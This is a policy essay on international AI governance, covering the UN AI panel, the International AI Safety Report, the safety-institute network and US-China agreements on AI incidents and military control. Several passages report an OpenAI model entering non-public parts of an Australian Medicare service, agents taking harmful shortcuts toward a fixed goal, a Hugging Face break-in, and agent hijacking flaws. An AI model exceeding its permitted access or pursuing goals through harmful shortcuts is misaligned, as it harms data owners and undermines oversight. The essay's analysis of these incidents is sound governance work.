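
Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the brief's emphasis. They argued that the harmful shortcuts were predictable because OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak limits, and that the main remedy should be to hold the company legally liable. They also thought the panel read too much intention into text the agents had generated. The first objection is only partly fair, since the panel discussed poor security and liability. But deciding whether an incident is mainly the model's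 fault or the company's is partly a political judgement, even when only scientists make it.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI safety summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government appointed him and provides the secretariat through its AI Security Institute. Governments and international organisations each nominate a representative to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. But the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its contents, so a country can support the report without approving each sentence.

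More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appeared in February 2026 with the support of about thirty countries and international organisations, including China. The United States took part in the first edition, published in January 2025. It commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, told Time. The other governments did not have to weaken or delay the text to win American support, as they might have had to at the IPCC.

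This arrangement gives governments a small role without a veto, which is close to what the developing countries wanted for the UN panel. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on one host government and one chair. Bengio leads both assessments and has strong views on the danger of losing control of AI, so agreement between the assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. At a session described in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he identified the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a major new risk. Seven months later, the UN panel chose an incident involving such agents for its first brief. The incident was important enough to explain that choice, but Tucker and colleagues had already asked the panel in July to explain how it chose its priorities.

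### From safety institutes to measurement

National AI safety institutes are government bodies and do not claim to be independent. Their advantage is access to models, whereas an assessment panel normally has to wait for someone to publish results. In late 2024, for example, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

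The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to share research and develop common ways of testing models. They later ran joint exercises on how well tests worked in different languages and on AI agents.

The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the technical work accurately and avoids a word that the American government had come to associate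 with unnecessary regulation. This is a clear example of depoliticisation. Members can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability without agreeing on what a company should do if its model has that ability.

China was not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025 several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it did not join the network. American and Chinese officials have therefore had to discuss AI elsewhere, including at summits between the two countries.

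### How independent are these bodies?

Governments have quite different powers over the four bodies.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who settles the text | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Elected scientists, mostly from government nominees | Governments approve the summary | Announced its departure in January 2026 |
| UN panel on AI | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Voted against the members |
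| International AI Safety Report | A chair appointed by Britain, with the secretariat | The chair and writers | Took part in 2025 but did not back the 2026 edition |
| Network of institutes | Each government staffs its own institute | The institutes | Founding member |

The September brief is the best evidence that the UN panel can work independently. In it, panel members criticised how a leading American company trained and tested its AI, and no government could soften the wording. But this was a fairly mild test of independence from governments, because the incident was already public and mainly embarrassed a company. Governments have much more to hide about military AI, which the panel is not allowed to examine. An annual report that criticised how one of the panel's donor governments used AI at home would be a better test.

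The panel's independence from companies is harder to establish. For the September brief, it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, along with wider research. In July, Tucker and colleagues had noticed the same problem with the preliminary report, in which the panel warned that developers assess the safety of their own systems but drew heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Even completely honest members could miss a danger that no company had disclosed.

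### Do governments act on the findings?

Governments have responded to the UN panel mainly by inviting it to meetings. When Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly in June, Uruguay's representative welcomed the panel as impartial before speaking for the developing countries. The preliminary report was then a starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. That meeting was designed to produce a co-chairs' summary, not binding commitments. In September Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, two days after the panel published its brief.

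These meetings show that governments are willing to listen, but not that the panel has changed any government's policy. It is too early to expect much, since the IPCC's influence grew over decades and the UN panel's first full annual report is not due until 2027. The larger difficulty is that many of the most advanced AI companies are American, and the American government rejected the panel before it published anything. Other governments could still use the panel's findings to set conditions for selling AI in their own markets.

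The national institutes have had a more direct effect. In 2025 the American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI, which had invited the testing and had a commercial reason to fix the flaws, did so within one business day. An institute would find it much harder to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model, especially if the institute's own government wanted that company to stay ahead of China.

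## What have the United States and China agreed to do together on AI?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both confirmed three agreements on AI: that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons; that the two governments should hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits; and that they should have a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty, and nobody inspects whether either side complies. American officials have described further agreements that China has not confirmed.

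### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to open official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, led by officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, included technical experts and came to discuss the risks of advanced systems. American officials had said beforehand that export controls were not up for negotiation. Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of North American affairs at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation. His side objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on Chinese AI, and the Americans complained about China's misuse of the technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

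The two governments had sent different kinds of people because the United States wanted to discuss AI as a technology, while China wanted to discuss its relationship with the United States, in which the chip controls were the main grievance. Both positions were reasonable, but they left the technical experts with few counterparts to talk to.

Cooperation was easier at the United Nations, where non-binding resolutions required less of both countries. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology.

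On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' most definite agreement on AI during the Biden years, and both governments reported it in their own accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

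The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that inform it. A president could keep full control of that decision and still launch a nuclear attack because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles. The American policy of 2022 went further, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The Lima statement also includes no way to check that either side complies. It probably changed little in practice, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but it gave later negotiators a sentence that both presidents had accepted.

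### The dialogue and the incident channel, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments decided to open a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the visit for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. US-based specialists were more guarded. The introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

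The two countries held the first session in September, during their eighth round of trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported it under the heading of consultations on economic and trade issues. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry then called it the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and concentrated on the incident channel. Earlier that month, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) had reported that Bessent thought "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

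Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later, and afterwards each government published its own list of results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel seventh, after drug enforcement and before the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

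The White House confirmed the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, except that it called the technology "super intelligence" throughout. It also said the two countries had agreed to use this term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses only "AI". This small discrepancy shows that an American claim about what "the two countries agreed" can go beyond anything China has said in public.

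In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent set out his aims for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would share testing methods and set up the alert channel. A longer version of the story, ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), says Bessent expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He wanted to avoid "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment in the same speech.

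### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The new American restrictions on remote access to chips took effect the same day. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the two leaders nevertheless held hands and hugged briefly, and Xi welcomed a foreign leader at the airport for the first time.

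Trump and Xi were further apart on AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In the official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi urged the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks, and Trump suggested more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". The report uses the American term in Trump's remarks and the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) confirms that the two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

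The day after the meeting, Bessent was more specific. He told the American television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

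These are quite different commitments. A rule covering "any military decisions" would forbid a ship's defences to shoot down an incoming missile automatically, which some navies already allow. A rule covering only the launch of "major" operations would permit that and nearly everything else, since no government starts a war without a person giving the order. Once someone had approved the operation, software could still pick thousands of targets. The Chinese report does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Until China confirms the understanding and it is put in writing, it is best treated as Bessent's account of a conversation.

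| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | Agreed, according to the White House | Uses "AI" in its list of results |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | Not in its list of results |
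| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in its report of the meeting |

It is also unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. China said in September that the next exchange would happen in November, and the White House said "by November". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date as of 17 November. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" was the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, it took place, but AI took up only a few sentences of an hour-long conversation that also covered Taiwan, farm exports and Iran. Neither the Chinese report of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials, or any document on testing or incidents.

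### What counts as an incident?

Some people have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said what kind of incident would justify using it. The governments also have not said who would answer or what the other side should do after a warning.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, also began as little more than a connection, and the two governments added rules later. In a 1971 agreement, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of signs that someone was interfering with its missile warning systems. These terms were specific enough that an officer on duty could tell fairly easily whether an event qualified.

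AI incidents are harder to define. In June 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing training and evaluation entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and might well have taken it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about this kind of mistake. He argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no common understanding of how to respond.

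The Australian case also shows a weakness in the channel that a better definition would not fix. The government of Australia, an American ally, did not learn of the intrusion until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). A government can warn its rival only about incidents that its own companies have noticed and reported, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules at least as much as on diplomacy.

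A channel is also useless if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on an existing secure line, and China refused the call. China has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations and to withhold them when relations are bad, which is when American officials most want them. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the current emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). We won't know whether that effort has succeeded until there is a crisis.

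### Which research could the two countries share?

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods raises the technical question of which safety research is suitable for cooperation between rivals. In 2025, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged fields of safety research by the risks of working with a rival, such as exposing secrets or strengthening the other side. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable.

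Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it, for example that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size. Verification methods do little to make a model more capable. Rivals also have a particular reason to develop them together, because neither would trust a device the other had designed alone. A joint design could still contain hidden flaws, however.

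The incident channel needs protocols, which are agreed procedures such as the steps a laboratory should follow when a model behaves unexpectedly in a test, or the information a warning should contain. A company can follow a procedure without revealing how its models work, and a rival that copies the procedure becomes safer without becoming much stronger.

By the same criteria, tests for dangerous abilities are riskier to share. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, testers need realistic networks, working attacks, and techniques for getting the best performance out of the model. Someone could use the test tasks to train a better attacker. A rival would learn from the results what the model can do, and perhaps which defences it can defeat. In biology, even a list of the questions could be a guide to the difficult steps in making a weapon.

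"Best practices for evaluating and testing" could mean either of these things. American and Chinese testers could fairly safely compare how many times to repeat a test, how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, and how to report uncertain results. They could also share harmless examples. They would have to keep the most dangerous tasks to themselves, so each side would learn the other's methods but not its findings. That would still be useful, because a government that understands its rival's methods can better judge its rival's assurances.

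The two countries seem to share some concerns about AI that they could discuss. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages, and finds considerable overlap in concerns about unreliable systems and about algorithms that nobody can inspect. Such documents are weak evidence of what governments will do, and agreeing that AI should be reliable is easier than agreeing on how to test it.

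It is also unclear who would attend for China. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be an obvious participant, but its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, may have no member that could speak for the Chinese government or see inside Chinese companies.

### Unofficial meetings of scientists

Scientists from the two countries began discussing these subjects well before their governments did. Diplomats call such private discussions "track two", to distinguish them from official talks. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together former officials, retired officers and technical experts to discuss AI and national security. One product was a glossary of AI terms in both languages, a modest achievement that looks more useful now that the two governments use different names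 for the technology.

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the talks, and the Financial Times reported them in January 2024.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest thing to Pugwash. Their participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. After a first meeting in England in October 2023, participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on red lines for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or deceive its designers about its abilities. In Venice later that year, they called for states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and fund independent research on verification. A meeting in Shanghai in July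 2025 focused on keeping advanced systems under human control.

Much of this resembles what the governments later took up. The scientists asked for emergency preparations in 2024, and the governments agreed on an incident channel in 2026. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control also resembles the language of the Shanghai statement. These similarities do not prove that the scientists influenced the governments. Chinese officials had been using similar language for years, and OpenAI's accidents in the summer of 2026 gave both governments a much more immediate reason to want a channel.

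The effect is a little easier to trace inside China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that eminent scientists, including Yao, had helped bring worries about catastrophic risk into elite debate. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. A year later the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk framework with "red lines" for abilities developers should not allow. Western companies were already using similar thresholds, so the idea may have reached Shanghai by several routes.

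The evidence that private meetings led to the 2024 nuclear statement is even weaker. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had been discussing limits on military AI for five years, but the State Department had also been asking China directly for a commitment. As with Pugwash and the test ban, the private meetings probably made an idea familiar to officials, who adopted it when their leaders wanted something to announce.

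### Should talks on AI be kept apart from trade and chips?

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even this. A narrow exchange could continue while the two countries argued about other issues, as the Group of Scientific Experts' work on seismic data did in the early 1980s.

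So far neither government has kept AI separate from the rest of the relationship. China's commerce ministry placed the first dialogue inside the trade talks, and the United States sent its Treasury Secretary. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI dialogue would lose the meetings in which it takes place. China has also suspended technical talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control talks, which had hardly begun, because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

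In practice, the two governments have kept their talks on AI somewhat separate from their competition. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and Xi welcomed Trump warmly in the week that the new chip restrictions came out. Both governments evidently thought they could argue about chips and still talk about accidents. But leaders who get on well can do this for a while without any institution to protect the talks, and it is not yet clear whether the talks would continue if one of them became angry or left office.

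A broader bargain would link issues instead of trying to keep them separate. China wanted relief from export controls at Geneva in 2024 and presumably still does, while the United States wants limits on dangerous uses of Chinese models. In principle, the United States could ease its controls in exchange for those limits. Such a deal might also last longer, since both sides would lose something tangible by breaking it.

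Trading chips for safety would let Chinese companies train more powerful models, which is what worries the United States most. The chips may also be worth less to China than they were. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy with a licence, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. He had an interest in playing down the effects of American policy, and he thought the Chinese were many years behind. But if Chinese buyers are turning down the chips already on offer, the United States would have to offer much better ones to get anything substantial in return.

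George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, favours starting with farm trade. He told Ng that it is relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips, and that early results could build trust. This is Mitrany's functionalism on a small scale. It has the same weakness, because selling soybeans to China may improve the mood at a summit but gives neither side a reason to believe what the other says about its AI models.

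Opponents of talks also have serious arguments. China might use technical exchanges to learn American methods, or use the promise of cooperation to delay new restrictions. It might agree to principles that nobody can verify and then ignore them, while American companies felt bound to comply. These are good reasons not to share dangerous tests or trade chips for promises, but much weaker reasons to refuse an incident channel, which gives away almost nothing and might stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Bessent believes an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and he still pressed for the channel.

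The narrow exchange seems the best of these options, mainly because it needs the least trust. It should have its own schedule and staff, so officials do not have to wait for the next round of tariff talks. A bargain over chips could come later if verification improved enough to check China's promises.

### Political agreements in need of scientists

The official record from 2023 to 2026 contains very little depoliticised scientific cooperation. Every step came from a meeting between the two presidents or from officials preparing one. Officials from the US Treasury, the White House and China's foreign and commerce ministries speak for the talks. No joint expert body has a budget, a mandate or a work programme, and nobody has announced a plan to create one. Scientists have supplied some of the vocabulary, and perhaps some of the ideas, for agreements that politicians made for their own reasons.

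In 2026 the politicians announced a channel for incidents before anyone had defined an incident. This reverses the order in Geneva in 1958, when scientists produced their numbers first and politicians fought over them afterwards. Starting with the politics has some advantages, because the leaders have committed themselves in public and no technical estimate can embarrass them later. It also leaves experts plenty to do, including defining an incident.

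The nuclear industry offers a model for that work. Since 1990 it has graded accidents on an international seven-level scale, from a minor anomaly to a disaster like Chernobyl. American and Chinese specialists could draw up a similar scale for AI, based on whether a system had escaped its developers' control, whether it had reached computers in another country and whether anyone could still shut it down. They could test the scale on incidents that are already public, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, without either side disclosing anything new. The governments would still have to decide which grade required them to call each other.
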